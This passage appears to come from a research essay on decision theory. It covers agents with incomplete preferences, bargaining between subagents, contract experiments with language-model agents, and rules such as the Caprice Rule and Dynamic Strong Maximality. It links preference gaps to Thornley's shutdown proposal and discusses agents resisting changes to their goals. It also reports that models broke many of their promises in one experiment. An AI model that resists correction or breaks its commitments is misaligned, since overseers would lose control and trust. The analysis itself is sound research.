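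Hidden preferences do affect how the members divide the gain. Suppose they have agreed to use Nash's bargaining solution, and David claims that pepperoni is worth only 1.1 to him instead of 2. The chance that anchovy outranks pepperoni rises from 1/36 to about 19%. David's true gain grows from 0.036 to 0.059, and John's shrinks from 0.072 to 0.027. If John also lies and claims that pepperoni is worth 2.1 to him instead of 3, the true gains are 0.049 for David and 0.046 for John. The more both exaggerate, the closer they come to the balanced contract, so the lies cancel out and the members still reach a deal. The problem the theorem describes can return when members don't know each other's rankings. John could then veto an anchovy pizza that he secretly likes, to demand something in return for his consent.

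The best reply for such cases is to settle many decisions together. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) gives each member a budget of claims that must match the known spread of his preferences. In the example above, if 100 independent swaps are at stake, John must spread his claims evenly between $0 and $1. He can exaggerate his dislike of one swap only by understating his dislike of another, so he does best to save his high claims for the swaps he minds most. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the loss from private information becomes negligible as the number of decisions grows. The method suits a committee that has no money and no way to compare its members' utilities, because it requires neither. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, had to loosen one bound in the original paper, but the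 share of lies still shrinks to zero. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined version for two-person bargaining in which the loss shrinks exponentially.

Linking doesn't help with a decision that the members face only once, but the theorem doesn't rule out efficient trade in every such case. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the theorem depends on how the two sides value money, and that fully efficient trade is possible if they are risk-averse enough. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an exception, in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each with equal probability. Selling at a price of 2 whenever both agree is then voluntary and efficient, and neither side gains by lying about its value.

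### The cost of making a deal

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase considered a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. If bargaining took no money or effort, the two would reach an efficient arrangement whether or not the rancher was liable for the damage. In practice, people have to find each other, negotiate, write terms and check that everyone keeps to them, and they give up deals that aren't worth the trouble.

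The pizza contract gains each member 0.048 points an evening. If David loses one point, the difference between pepperoni and mushroom, by negotiating it, he needs 21 evenings to recover that point. Larger committees have more to negotiate. Two members with unrelated rankings of 100 options disagree on half of the 4,950 pairs on average. The burden of negotiating needn't prevent a merger altogether, since members can fill the gaps that matter most and leave the rest. The committee's preferences would then be mostly complete.

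Bargaining costs may also fall. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) cite economists who speculate that AI agents could lower these costs enough to bring about a "Coasean Singularity", in which self-interested agents everywhere make tailor-made agreements.

Another commenter objected that even if bargaining is easy, members may have preferences about the dealing itself. Suppose David loses 0.1 points when dinner is left to a random draw, because he dislikes the draw itself. He would then refuse the 7/9 contract, which otherwise gains him only 0.048. With three uniform offers, he could instead agree that both members simply give up their vetoes, which still gains him 0.032. Under the pepperoni-heavy forecast, David loses from that exchange, and no other complete ranking suits both members without a draw, so the committee's preferences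 stay incomplete. One can reply that "pepperoni after a draw" is a different outcome from "pepperoni", and that David is ranking these outcomes correctly. On that view, members still never pass up a deal they would all prefer, but the committee doesn't end up with a complete ranking of pizzas.

### Different forecasts

The balanced contract relies on a shared forecast of offers. Suppose instead that David expects the pepperoni-heavy offers of the earlier example and John the mushroom-heavy ones. Each then expects his own concession to come up often and the other's rarely. These are the gains that each member expects, by his own forecast:

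| Who gives up his veto | David's expected gain | John's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.076 | −0.040 |
| Only John | +0.036 | −0.120 |
| Only David | −0.104 | +0.064 |

No random draw among these versions suits both members. Both lose if both give up their vetoes, so including that version only makes a draw worse for them. To break even, David needs "only John" to come up at least 2.9 times as often as "only David", while John needs "only David" to come up about 1.9 times as often as "only John".

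The members can restore a deal without money by making a bet of the kind that Wentworth and Lorell hoped might rescue the argument. The first offer other than cheese settles their ranking for the evening. If it is pepperoni, they adopt David's ranking, and if it is mushroom, John's. If it is anchovy, they adopt John's with probability 0.6 and David's otherwise. If it is sausage, they already have the best pizza. By their own forecasts, David gains 0.038 and John 0.031, and the committee always acts on a complete ranking.

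The bet is in the pepperoni clause, which lets the committee go on to trade pepperoni for anchovy, a trade David wants and John doesn't. David thinks a first offer of pepperoni is four times as likely as John thinks it is, so the clause raises David's expected utility by 0.12 and lowers John's by only 0.06. The anchovy clause makes up for John's loss. As with the cake in Critch's example, each member gains only according to his own forecast, and the forecasts conflict. If the offers turn out to be uniform, the deal leaves David 0.032 and John 0.022 worse off than the veto rule would.

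### Keeping a promise that has already paid off

Suppose the committee holds mushroom and is offered anchovy and then pepperoni. Under the contract, John first allows the swap to anchovy, which lowers his score from 2 points to 1 and raises David's from 1 to 3. When pepperoni is offered, keeping his promise would lower David's score by a point, and John has nothing left to withhold. If David cares only about pizza, he vetoes the swap. John can foresee this, so he blocks the first swap, and the committee stays with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni. Economists call this the hold-up problem, because one side does its part first and the other can then refuse to do its own.

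Repeated dealing can deter cheating if it is likely enough to continue. Suppose David and John make a new contract every evening, and each refuses to deal again once the other has cheated. A cheat gains at most one point and loses 0.048 points on every later evening. Cheating is therefore unprofitable only if each evening has more than about a 95% chance of being followed by another.

Courts solve the problem by punishing whoever breaks the deal. To do this, a court has to know what the members agreed to and what happened afterwards. That is easy in the pizza example, where the judge needs only the list of offers and the result of the draw. It is harder when the terms are vague or when no outsider can observe the members.

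If a designer or a training process fixes the preferences in advance, as Wentworth and Lorell suggest, the members make no promises that they could later break. The incentive to merge then has to come from the designer, who may want something different from the members. A designer who leaves gaps in an agent's preferences on purpose has no reason to fill them.

Members who can modify themselves could delete their own vetoes, which makes the promise permanent. But if John deletes his veto first, David does better by keeping his own. They therefore need to delete their vetoes simultaneously, or through someone they both trust.

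Soares claims that sufficiently capable members need none of this. In his example of the million-dollar offers, Alice and Bob can keep their agreement without paying each other because they follow a decision theory that evaluates whole policies instead of single acts. David, reasoning this way, treats "veto the pepperoni" as part of a policy that John has already predicted. Under that policy John never allows the anchovy, so David gets mushroom, worth 1 point to him, instead of pepperoni, worth 2. David therefore keeps his promise. The argument works only if John can predict David well and David knows it. If John's prediction doesn't depend on what David is disposed to do, David gains by breaking his word. Soares's claim that capable members will manage this is plausible, but he offers no proof.

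### One seat in the boat

A doctoral student at MIT who posts as xuan objected that the merger argument needs trades that members can reverse and repeat. Suppose David and John would each rather live than die. They would not agree to exchange "John alive, David dead" for "John dead, David alive", or the reverse. Adding a third possibility, that John lives in prison, gives the same strong incompleteness as in the pizza example. In theory, the two could gain on average by agreeing to move from "John imprisoned, David dead" to "John dead, David alive" and then to "John free, David dead", but the first move is impossible because it would bring David back to life. xuan expects similar trouble wherever a choice permanently rules out others, as when people decide how to live or a society decides what to become.

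Another commenter answered that an impossible trade is an offer with probability zero. The members lose nothing by promising to accept it, and a utility function then describes everything they actually do.

In reply, xuan described a case where the offer is possible. David and John are dying slowly on a desert island, and a boat may arrive with room for only one of them. Neither would agree to let the other take the seat. xuan expects bargaining to break down and one of them to kill the other, so that an arbitrary fight decides who gets the seat.

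In this example, the members may fail to agree even though a deal would benefit both. Before the boat arrives, John and David could both improve their odds by agreeing to draw lots for the seat, like the random draw in the pizza contract. Suppose a fight has a 20% chance of killing both, and John otherwise wins four times out of five. John then has a 64% chance of living and David 16%. A lottery that gives John the seat with probability 74% and David with 26% is better for both. But the deal is hard to enforce, because the loser of the draw has nothing to lose by fighting, and neither man will have a later chance to punish a broken promise. They may also disagree about who would win a fight, and each has reason to overstate his strength, which the other can't fully observe.

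### Experiments with agents that can sign contracts

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) tests some of these obstacles on artificial agents. One agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do, and any agent can veto it. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 0 and leaves the other with −3. Under a contract that transfers 1.5 from a defector to the other player, each player does best by cooperating whatever the other does, and both prefer to sign.

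They proved that if agents observe everything and can write sufficiently detailed contracts, then every equilibrium in which agents never rely on empty threats gives the highest possible total reward. The result also assumes that the contract changes the rewards directly, so nobody can break it, and that reward is transferable, which David's and John's points are not. The proposer takes the whole gain and leaves the others as well off as they would be without a deal. If two agents can make proposals, the outcome may be inefficient, because one may use its proposal to strengthen its position for the next round.

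Christoffersen and colleagues had groups of two, four and eight agents learn five games by trial and error. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best total reward at all three group sizes. In harder games, such as one where somebody must clean a river before apples will grow for everyone, ordinary training often settled on poor contracts in larger groups, even though enforcement was perfect. The researchers then trained agents in two stages. Agents first learned what they would earn under randomly chosen contracts, then learned which contracts to propose and accept. In the three most complex games, this nearly always did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximize the group's reward.

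Language models can write contracts in words and argue about them. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in four social dilemmas, games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player has a reason not to. The group included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, and the researchers told each model to maximize its own points. Each player proposed a contract with payments that depended on everyone's actions, the players voted on the proposals, and the winner took effect if all accepted it. On a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation, the average results were:

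| Mechanism | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation among changing partners | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Delegating to a mediator | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the more successful models. Payoffs then reached 0.99 or more with contracts, mediators or repetition, but fell to 0.02 without any mechanism. In theory, all the mechanisms can sustain full cooperation if the game is likely enough to continue, so the differences in payoff come from how well the models used them. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Writing a good proposal was sometimes harder than getting one approved. In a game where one player must trust another to share the returns on an investment, most models' contracts made cooperation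 a stable choice only 50% to 67% of the time.

The experiment by Wyse and colleagues is closer to the hold-up problem. Two copies of the same model cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares, spending a chip of the matching colour for each step. Each player starts with chips of mostly one colour, and earns 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for every chip left. Players can promise to spend chips on each other's later steps, but nothing enforces these promises. Across six models, players broke 32% of them, ranging from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the small Qwen-3-30B.

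Players could also negotiate a contract before the first move, and they accepted one 86% of the time. Contracts that a program enforced square by square raised the joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79% of the time with such a contract and 61% without one. When the contract stayed in ordinary language and another model interpreted it at each move, both players finished these boards only 46% of the time, less often than with no contract. These contracts covered about as many squares as the programmed ones, but players who had them proposed fewer than half as many further trades, often saying that the contract, though incomplete, already covered them.

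Signed contracts also did not always help both players. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, enforced contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Nearly half of these contracts gave both players the same number of squares, although the stronger player could have asked for more. Wyse and colleagues ran most of the models only once per board and always paired a model with a copy of itself, so the results provide little evidence about how differently built members would bargain.

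### Members inside one system

David and John are separate people, but members of a committee inside one AI system might share a memory and be able to inspect one another, which would weaken several of these obstacles. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies only when each side's value is private. If John can read David's utilities directly, David can't understate his liking for pepperoni. This works only if a member's utilities are in a form others can read, and a member that controls what the others see can still bluff. Shared memory also gives the members the same evidence about future offers. They may still interpret it differently, but they can bet on any remaining disagreement.

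Inspection could help most with enforcement. If John can examine David's decision procedure, he can check, before accepting the anchovy, that David will let the pepperoni through. That would give him the reliable prediction Soares's argument requires. Tewolde and colleagues include games between programs that can read each other's code in their list of mechanisms still to be tested. A shared program could also apply the contract automatically, like the enforced contracts on the coloured board, and hold the two islanders to their lottery.

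If the members can't change the program's veto rule, only a designer or a training process can merge them, however well they understand each other. Some members, such as frozen reward models, can't negotiate at all. A shared memory also wouldn't satisfy a member that objects to random draws, or settle a dispute between two members that each insist on a different fair split.

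## Can an agent keep its gaps and still take every sure gain?

Most of the obstacles in the previous section arise between members who must agree. An agent without members can also have preference gaps. It has nobody to bargain with, but it can still miss sure gains, as the committee does when it keeps its mushroom pizza. *Why Not Subagents?* attributes such misses to the gaps themselves. In comments on that essay, Thornley attributes them to the veto rule instead, and argues that an agent that looks further ahead can take sure gains without giving up its gaps.

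### Choosing among whole sequences of trades

Thornley's replacement is the Caprice Rule, named after a similar rule the philosopher Brian Weatherson proposed for agents with several probability estimates. The agent considers every sequence of trades open to it. It rejects a sequence if another would leave it with something that ranks at least as high on all its utility functions and higher on at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the sequences that remain.

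Suppose an agent has both David's and John's utility functions, holds pepperoni, and knows it will be offered anchovy and then mushroom (the souring pump). It could end with any of the three, but mushroom is worse than pepperoni on both scales, so it ends with pepperoni or anchovy. Now suppose it holds mushroom and knows it will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni (the sweetening pump). It again avoids ending with mushroom, so it must accept the anchovy, which it can then keep or trade for pepperoni.

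Wentworth replied that an agent can think ahead and still not know which offers will come. Thornley answers by treating each plan as a lottery. Suppose the agent holds mushroom, can swap it for anchovy now, and expects a 60% chance of being offered pepperoni later. A plan to accept both swaps is worth 2.4 points on David's scale and 2.2 on John's, while keeping mushroom is worth 1 and 2, so the agent won't keep mushroom. If the probability is only 40%, the plan is worth 2.6 and 1.8. Keeping mushroom is then better on John's scale but worse on David's, so the agent may do either.

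This protects the agent, but members can now end up worse off than they started, which the veto rule prevented. In the sweetening pump, the Caprice Rule allows the agent to stop at anchovy, which is worth 1 point to John, who started with 2. A single diner torn between two tastes may not mind this, but if John were a real person, he would refuse to let the committee choose arbitrarily between anchovy and pepperoni, and would bargain over how it chooses. For a committee with real members, the Caprice Rule therefore narrows the options to those worth bargaining over, but the members still have to bargain.

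#### Sticking to the plan

An agent that follows the Caprice Rule must also remember the options it has turned down. Suppose it has swapped pepperoni for anchovy and is now offered mushroom. If it compares only anchovy and mushroom, it finds a gap and might accept. The rule forbids the trade because the agent could have kept pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom.

Decision theorists distinguish several ways of handling such sequences. A naive agent starts on whichever plan it likes best at each step, but may switch plans later. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices, works backwards from them, and picks the best plan it will actually carry out. A resolute agent, which the philosopher Edward McClennen described in 1990, chooses a plan at the start and follows it.

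Resolute choice is controversial because it can require an agent to act against its preferences. An agent whose preferences run in a circle can avoid a money pump by planning to stop partway round, but it must then refuse a swap that it would prefer to make. An agent with gaps never has to act against its preferences, because its plan only settles choices between options that it doesn't rank, such as anchovy and mushroom. Gustafsson's objection, that a rejected option gives no reason for anything once it is gone, still applies, but an agent with gaps gives up much less by ignoring it.

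#### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* generalizes a rule that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, applies to a single choice. The agent removes every option that it ranks below another, and then any option that it regards as exactly as good as one it has removed. The second step matters only for agents whose preferences aren't transitive. Such an agent might prefer X to Y and be indifferent between Y and Z, yet have no preference between X and Z. The usual rule removes only Y, so the agent could choose Z. Strong Maximality also removes Z, because the agent regards it as exactly as good as Y, and this leaves only X.

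Dynamic Strong Maximality extends this to sequences. At each step the agent may follow a plan if:

- the plan passes Bradley's test against the other plans still open to it;
- no other plan that passed the test at an earlier step was strictly better.

The second condition gives the agent its memory, and it only ever chooses between plans that the agent doesn't rank against each other at that moment. If preferences are transitive, as David's and John's are, the Caprice Rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality and resolute choice among undominated plans all allow the same results in the pumps:

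| Situation | Veto rule | The three far-sighted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Holds pepperoni, offered anchovy, then mushroom | Pepperoni | Pepperoni or anchovy |
| Holds mushroom, offered anchovy, then pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy or pepperoni |
| Holds nothing, picks a menu: mushroom or better-crust anchovy, or else pepperoni or plain anchovy | No guidance | Pepperoni or better-crust anchovy |

The last row is the dual-souring pump, in which a committee has no status quo to default to. An agent that picks the menu with mushroom has given up pepperoni, so it must take the better anchovy.

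### What Petersen proves

Petersen first shows that no series of offers can force a loss on an agent whose preferences contain no harmful cycles, even if the agent considers each offer in isolation. A short-sighted agent may still take a loss through choices that its preferences permit but don't require. The main theorems also rule out that kind of loss, along with missed gains, for agents that use Dynamic Strong Maximality.

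If the agent knows every choice it will face, a plan that is acceptable at the start stays acceptable as the agent carries it out, and any plan it finds acceptable later was already acceptable at the start. The agent therefore only reaches outcomes that no other available outcome beats.

The result also holds when chance events intervene, provided that the agent's preferences stay fixed and that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A sophisticated agent, which works backwards from its later choices, doesn't need the condition about probabilities, so the theorem covers even puzzles in which a predictor acts on a forecast of the agent's future decision. But Petersen shows that a sophisticated agent that follows only Bradley's rule can still end up with something worse than it could have had, because it compares options only locally, at each step.

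These theorems counter the claim that an agent with gaps in its preferences must miss sure gains. They assume a finite number of plans and exact probabilities. They also take the agent's preferences between uncertain plans as given, so whether a plan counts as missing a gain depends on which lotteries the agent prefers.

#### Do the gaps survive?

An agent might avoid losses only by gradually giving up its gaps. Petersen calls this trammelling, where repeated choices shrink the set of options an agent is free to choose among. If trammelling went far enough, the agent would end up acting on a complete ranking.

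Petersen and Eric Chen argue that this doesn't happen to an agent that knows its decision tree (the full map of the choices and chance events ahead) or has probabilities for the trees it might face. They picture a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each the same distance away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict that it will eat. But it could just as well have gone to the water, so its first steps haven't removed an option that was open to it at the start. Petersen presents this as a conceptual argument, without a proof.

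Petersen proves that trammelling doesn't occur when an agent meets unforeseen choices that only rearrange outcomes it already knew about. New outcomes can cause some trammelling. Suppose the agent chooses anchovy when it could have had pepperoni, and then receives an unforeseen offer of mushroom. It has a gap between anchovy and mushroom, but it will reliably refuse the offer, because it prefers pepperoni to mushroom and could have had pepperoni.

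The theorem that limits this effect assumes that outcomes fall into separate classes, and that each outcome is ranked against every other outcome in its class and none outside it. Under that assumption, the agent can always still choose between the best outcomes of the different classes, no matter how many surprises it meets.

That condition is demanding. If the menu contained only mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, the first two would form one class and anchovy another. Adding sausage violates the condition, because sausage ranks above all three and so belongs to both classes. Most everyday gaps violate it for the same reason. Someone who can't choose between careers in accounting and music would probably take the accounting job for ten times the salary. The theorem suits gaps that remain however much either option improves, such as those in Thornley's shutdown proposal.

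### Does a plan already complete the preferences?

A few months after Petersen's article appeared, Wentworth objected that its definition of trammelling missed the problem. As Wentworth understood the rule, the agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the start and then behaves as though it had a complete ranking that fits the plan. Nobody can say beforehand which ranking it will be, but Wentworth didn't see why that should matter, since the completion would still take place, only at time zero.

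Petersen replied by distinguishing what an agent may choose from what it does choose. If it picks anchovy from a menu of pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy, an observer can't infer that it prefers anchovy to pepperoni, because it might choose pepperoni next time. Petersen answered another reader with an example of choices that don't fit any complete ranking. From the menu {A⁺, A, B}, the agent sometimes takes A⁺ and sometimes B. From {A⁺, B, B⁺}, it sometimes takes A⁺ and sometimes B⁺. The first pattern fits a complete ranking only if A⁺ and B rank equally. But B⁺ is better than B, so B⁺ would then rank above A⁺, and the agent would never take A⁺ from the second menu.

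This is right if the two menus are separate decisions. If they are parts of one plan, the answer changes. Suppose the agent will face both menus on successive evenings, and that points simply add up across evenings. Let A be mushroom, A⁺ pepperoni, B anchovy, and B⁺ an anchovy pizza with a better crust, worth 0.1 points more on both scales. These are two of the possible plans:

| First evening | Second evening | David's total | John's total |
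|---|---|---|---|
| Anchovy | Pepperoni | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Pepperoni | Better anchovy | 5.1 | 4.1 |

The plan in the first row shows the pattern that no complete ranking allows, and the plan in the second row beats it on both scales. A far-sighted agent would therefore avoid the choices that would have revealed its gap to an observer. Petersen's two-stage example works the same way. An agent that picks from {A, B⁺} and then from {A⁺, B} may end with any pair except A and B, because it could have had A⁺ and B⁺.

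This is because, as with Critch's weighted sums, an efficient plan trades David's points for John's at the same rate throughout. So the more of its life an agent covers with a single plan, the more consistently it must behave like a maximizer with fixed weights, and to that extent Wentworth's objection is correct. The gap remains in the choice of weights, which the agent's preferences don't determine. An agent that plans each task separately can use different weights each time.

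Wentworth and Petersen made some progress in finding where they disagreed. Wentworth came to see the central issue as the agent's revealed preferences, which an observer could infer from its choices. The rule starts from preferences with gaps, but the agent's behaviour might reveal preferences without them. Wentworth wanted to know whether the gaps would still show in the behaviour of a capable agent in a rich environment. Petersen saw no reason for pessimism in the results, but hadn't yet worked out how Dynamic Strong Maximality would combine with the other conditions in Thornley's proposal.

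The issue came up again in the discussion of *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem*. One commenter is optimistic that the difficulties can be overcome, but warns that adopting something like the Caprice Rule isn't automatically enough to keep gaps in revealed preferences. A reply points out that trammelling can only turn gaps into preferences, not reverse preferences the agent already has, so a designer can still rely on those.

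#### Trading without members

Petersen also objected that an agent with gaps need not have members. Wentworth suspected that this didn't matter, because if members representing an agent's preferences would make a deal, the agent should commit in advance to act the same way, but hadn't worked through the mathematics.

Another commenter on Petersen's article developed the idea further. An agent without members can notice that its preferences split into several completions, and that it can trade them against one another so that all of them gain. Like a committee, it would do this to get more for itself as a whole. The commenter's test case was the sweetening pump. An agent that sees the whole sequence must accept B to reach A⁺, so it either misses that gain or crosses the gap on purpose, just as members who had made a deal would.

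Petersen answered that the agent is still free to finish with either A⁺ or B, which doesn't look like the result of a negotiation between two members. The commenter replied that the agent's first move is still forced. Both are right about the pizza version. The agent can freely end with either anchovy or pepperoni, but it always gives up mushroom for anchovy, even though it doesn't rank those two. Whether that is harmless depends on whether anyone relies on the agent never to deliberately trade between options it doesn't rank.

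### Does the agent itself have a reason to sign?

Petersen asked Wentworth for an example of a commitment that the agent, and not just its members, would strictly prefer to acting on Dynamic Strong Maximality. The pizza contract gives better odds to an agent that uses the veto rule, but in any single run it never produces a result that the agent prefers to the one it would have had without the contract.

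A coin toss gives a small example of this. Without a contract, the agent gets mushroom on heads and anchovy on tails. With one, it gets anchovy on heads and pepperoni on tails. The contract keeps the chance of anchovy at one half and replaces mushroom with pepperoni. But the agent swaps mushroom for anchovy on heads and anchovy for pepperoni on tails, and it has a preference gap between the two toppings in each swap.

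Philosophers call such examples opaque sweetening and disagree about them. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, set out two principles that conflict here. Stochastic Dominance requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible result, the first gamble offers at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some result a higher chance. Statewise Maximality allows an agent not to prefer a gamble if the gamble would not give a preferred result however the coin landed. The first principle requires the agent to prefer the contract, while the second allows it not to.

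The full pizza contract meets the test of Stochastic Dominance too:

| Chance of ending with | Veto rule | Contract with the 7/9 draw |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom or something better | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Anchovy or something better | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| Pepperoni or something better | 0.720 | 0.768 |
| Sausage | 0.488 | 0.488 |

If both members gave up their vetoes, the figure for anchovy would drop to 0.640 and the test would fail. So the random draw that Wentworth and Lorell introduced to satisfy both members is also useful to an agent without members.

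#### The case for Stochastic Dominance

Defenders of Statewise Maximality argue that the agent has no reason to prefer the contract before the coin lands, because a fully informed agent would not prefer the contract's result on either heads or tails. Francis and Gustafsson reply that agents can't always defer to their informed selves. Suppose one gamble gives an extra dollar on heads and another gives it on tails. The agent knows it will prefer one of them once the coin lands, but it should be indifferent now.

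Another defence is that agents ultimately care about final results, and the contract never produces a preferred one. Francis and Gustafsson answer that what matters is the considerations behind the preferences. Someone torn between law and poetry cares about money and fulfilment. If one coin toss gives law on heads and poetry on tails, and another gives the reverse plus a dollar either way, the considerations of fulfilment cancel out and the second toss is better by a dollar. In the pizza example, David's and John's scales correspond to money and fulfilment. On heads the contract adds 2 points to David's scale and takes 1 from John's, and on tails it does the reverse, so on average it raises both scales.

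Francis and Gustafsson also give a direct argument. They assume that preferences are transitive. They also assume the Sure-Thing Principle, by which an agent comparing two gambles can ignore any circumstances in which both give the same result. And they assume that if one result is at least as good as another in every respect the agent cares about, it doesn't matter which of the two comes with heads and which with tails. Cheese is worse than both mushroom and anchovy on every scale, so the last assumption covers both of those pairs. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

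| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
| G₂ | Cheese | Anchovy | Mushroom |
| G₃ | Anchovy | Cheese | Mushroom |
| G₄ | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |

Each gamble swaps cheese with one other topping in the gamble above it, and the agent is indifferent to such swaps. By transitivity, it is indifferent between G₁ and G₄. Those two gambles give the same result in state 3, so the agent can ignore that state. It therefore doesn't care whether it gets mushroom in state 1 and anchovy in state 2 or the reverse, although it has a gap between mushroom and anchovy.

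In the coin toss, the agent is therefore indifferent between "mushroom on heads, anchovy on tails" and "anchovy on heads, mushroom on tails". The contract gives anchovy on heads and pepperoni on tails, so the agent prefers it to the second gamble because it prefers pepperoni to mushroom. By transitivity, the agent must also prefer the contract to the first gamble.

Someone who rejects this conclusion has to give up one of the assumptions. The most likely candidate is the Sure-Thing Principle, because it is closely related to the independence axiom, which Garrabrant's fair-minded couple violates. Repetition also weakens the case for indifference. If David and John used the contract for 1,000 evenings, with a fresh draw each time, they could expect about 48 more pepperoni pizzas and 48 fewer mushroom ones. From the odds above, I calculate that each would have a more than 99% chance of coming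 out ahead. An agent that cares about the whole series would almost certainly end up with a result it prefers.

#### An agent that already plans ahead

So a veto-following agent has a reason to sign if it accepts Stochastic Dominance, and may lack one if it doesn't. An agent that uses Dynamic Strong Maximality and ranks lotteries by expected utility on both scales rejects the veto rule from the outset, because acting on the middle ranking has higher expected utility on each. It will choose a plan on the Pareto frontier, which no contract can improve on from its own point of view. This explains why Petersen could doubt that a suitable example existed. Wentworth also gets the result he was arguing for, because the agent's plan for the evening already achieves what a contract would.

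A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay went further in the other direction, and argued that an agent with gaps can't reasonably keep mushroom even when a later offer of pepperoni is only 50% likely. If it accepts the anchovy, it will either reach pepperoni, which is better than mushroom, or be left with anchovy, which is no worse. Thornley rejected the principle behind this, that an agent should prefer a gamble if it might do better and can't do worse. Francis and Gustafsson reject it too, because it produces cycles. Take three equally likely states again:

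| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom |
| H₂ | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
| H₃ | Anchovy | Mushroom | Pepperoni |

H₁ beats H₂ in state 1 and isn't ranked against it in the other states. In the same way, H₂ beats H₃ in state 2 and H₃ beats H₁ in state 3. An agent that followed the principle would therefore prefer H₁ to H₂, H₂ to H₃, and H₃ to H₁, which is a cycle.

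Thornley illustrates the alternative with a person who values love and money but is unsure how to trade them off, giving love a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and money the rest. An accounting career scores 0 for love and 10 for money, or 11 with a raise, and a music career scores 10 for love and 0 for money. A gamble with a 10% chance of the better-paid accounting job and a 90% chance of music averages 9 for love and 1.1 for money. The gamble scores 5.84 against 4 for the plain accounting job if love has a weight of 0.6, but 4.26 against 6 if love has a weight of 0.4. The person therefore still has no preference between the two, and loses nothing by keeping this gap.

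#### Indifference to being completed

An agent with no reason to complete its preferences may also have no reason to keep them incomplete. Agents usually resist changes to their goals because a changed agent would make choices that the present one regards as worse. Thornley concedes that this reason doesn't apply to gaps. If an agent has a gap between X and Y and comes to prefer X, it will choose X over Y in future, which the present agent doesn't regard as worse.

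One commenter thought the Caprice Rule would lead to completion anyway, since each choice across a gap restricts later choices. Thornley agreed that these restrictions accumulate, but noted that an agent's preferences would be complete only after it had faced a wide enough range of options, which might take very long or never happen. Thornley mentions two possible defences against completion. The philosopher Timothy Luke Williamson has argued that filling a gap often makes an agent choose badly, by its present standards, between other options. Designers might also train an agent to value keeping its pattern of preferences. At the time, Thornley was not yet convinced by Williamson's argument and didn't want to rely on such training.

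### Who notices a missed gain?

Thornley poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks that missed gains will push an agent towards complete preferences. If the agent is far-sighted, it can take the gain by following the Caprice Rule, so it has no need to complete its preferences. If it is short-sighted, it keeps its mushroom without knowing that trading it would have led to pepperoni, so it never notices the loss and has no motive to change. Thornley compares this agent to a person who fails to buy a lottery ticket that, unknown to them, would have won.

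Wentworth and Lorell's setting avoids the dilemma by dividing the two roles between a short-sighted agent and a far-sighted designer or training process, which accounts for what the agent can't foresee. One commenter defended this division by pointing out that money pumps in general depend on it. A short-sighted agent with circular preferences would keep trading in a circle, losing a little each time around while satisfying its preferences at every step. If capable agents don't behave like this, something must have selected against it.

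Thornley accepts that a designer may complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but denies that this supports the traditional argument, in which a capable agent sees for itself that it should become a maximizer. Designers can also leave the gaps in place, and should if the gaps help to keep the agent under control. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps towards a better score, is harder to dismiss because it might complete an agent's preferences whether or not anyone intends it to. Thornley called this a possible obstacle that still needed work.

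Another commenter noticed a weakness in this division of roles. Short-sightedness causes an agent to miss gains, so it would be odd for training to remove every missed gain yet leave the agent short-sighted. Training that rewards long-run results should also reward looking ahead, and Petersen's theorems apply to an agent that looks ahead. The worry about such an agent is Wentworth's, that a long enough plan behaves like a complete ranking.

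### Is a complete agent simpler?

A different argument is that agents with gaps can avoid losses but are unlikely to arise. In the discussion of *Trying to deconfuse some core AI x-risk problems*, a dialogue published in 2023, one participant claimed that for any interesting and capable agent with gaps, someone could build a similarly powerful agent with complete preferences, which would often be simpler and more natural. When another reader cited Petersen's article against this, the first replied that there was no conflict, because anyone who could build an agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality could just as easily build one with complete preferences, which wouldn't need such a rule.

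This claim has some merit. An agent with a utility function can choose by looking only at the options now available, while an agent with gaps must either remember what it has passed up or stick to a plan. Filling the gaps replaces that memory with a fixed ranking. But the claim comes without a proof or a measure of simplicity, and even if a simpler agent exists, training might not find it. Filling the gaps also removes the property they were meant to provide. In the same exchange, the participant accepted that the rule might be useful to someone who specifically wants an agent with unusual preferences, such as total indifference to being shut down.

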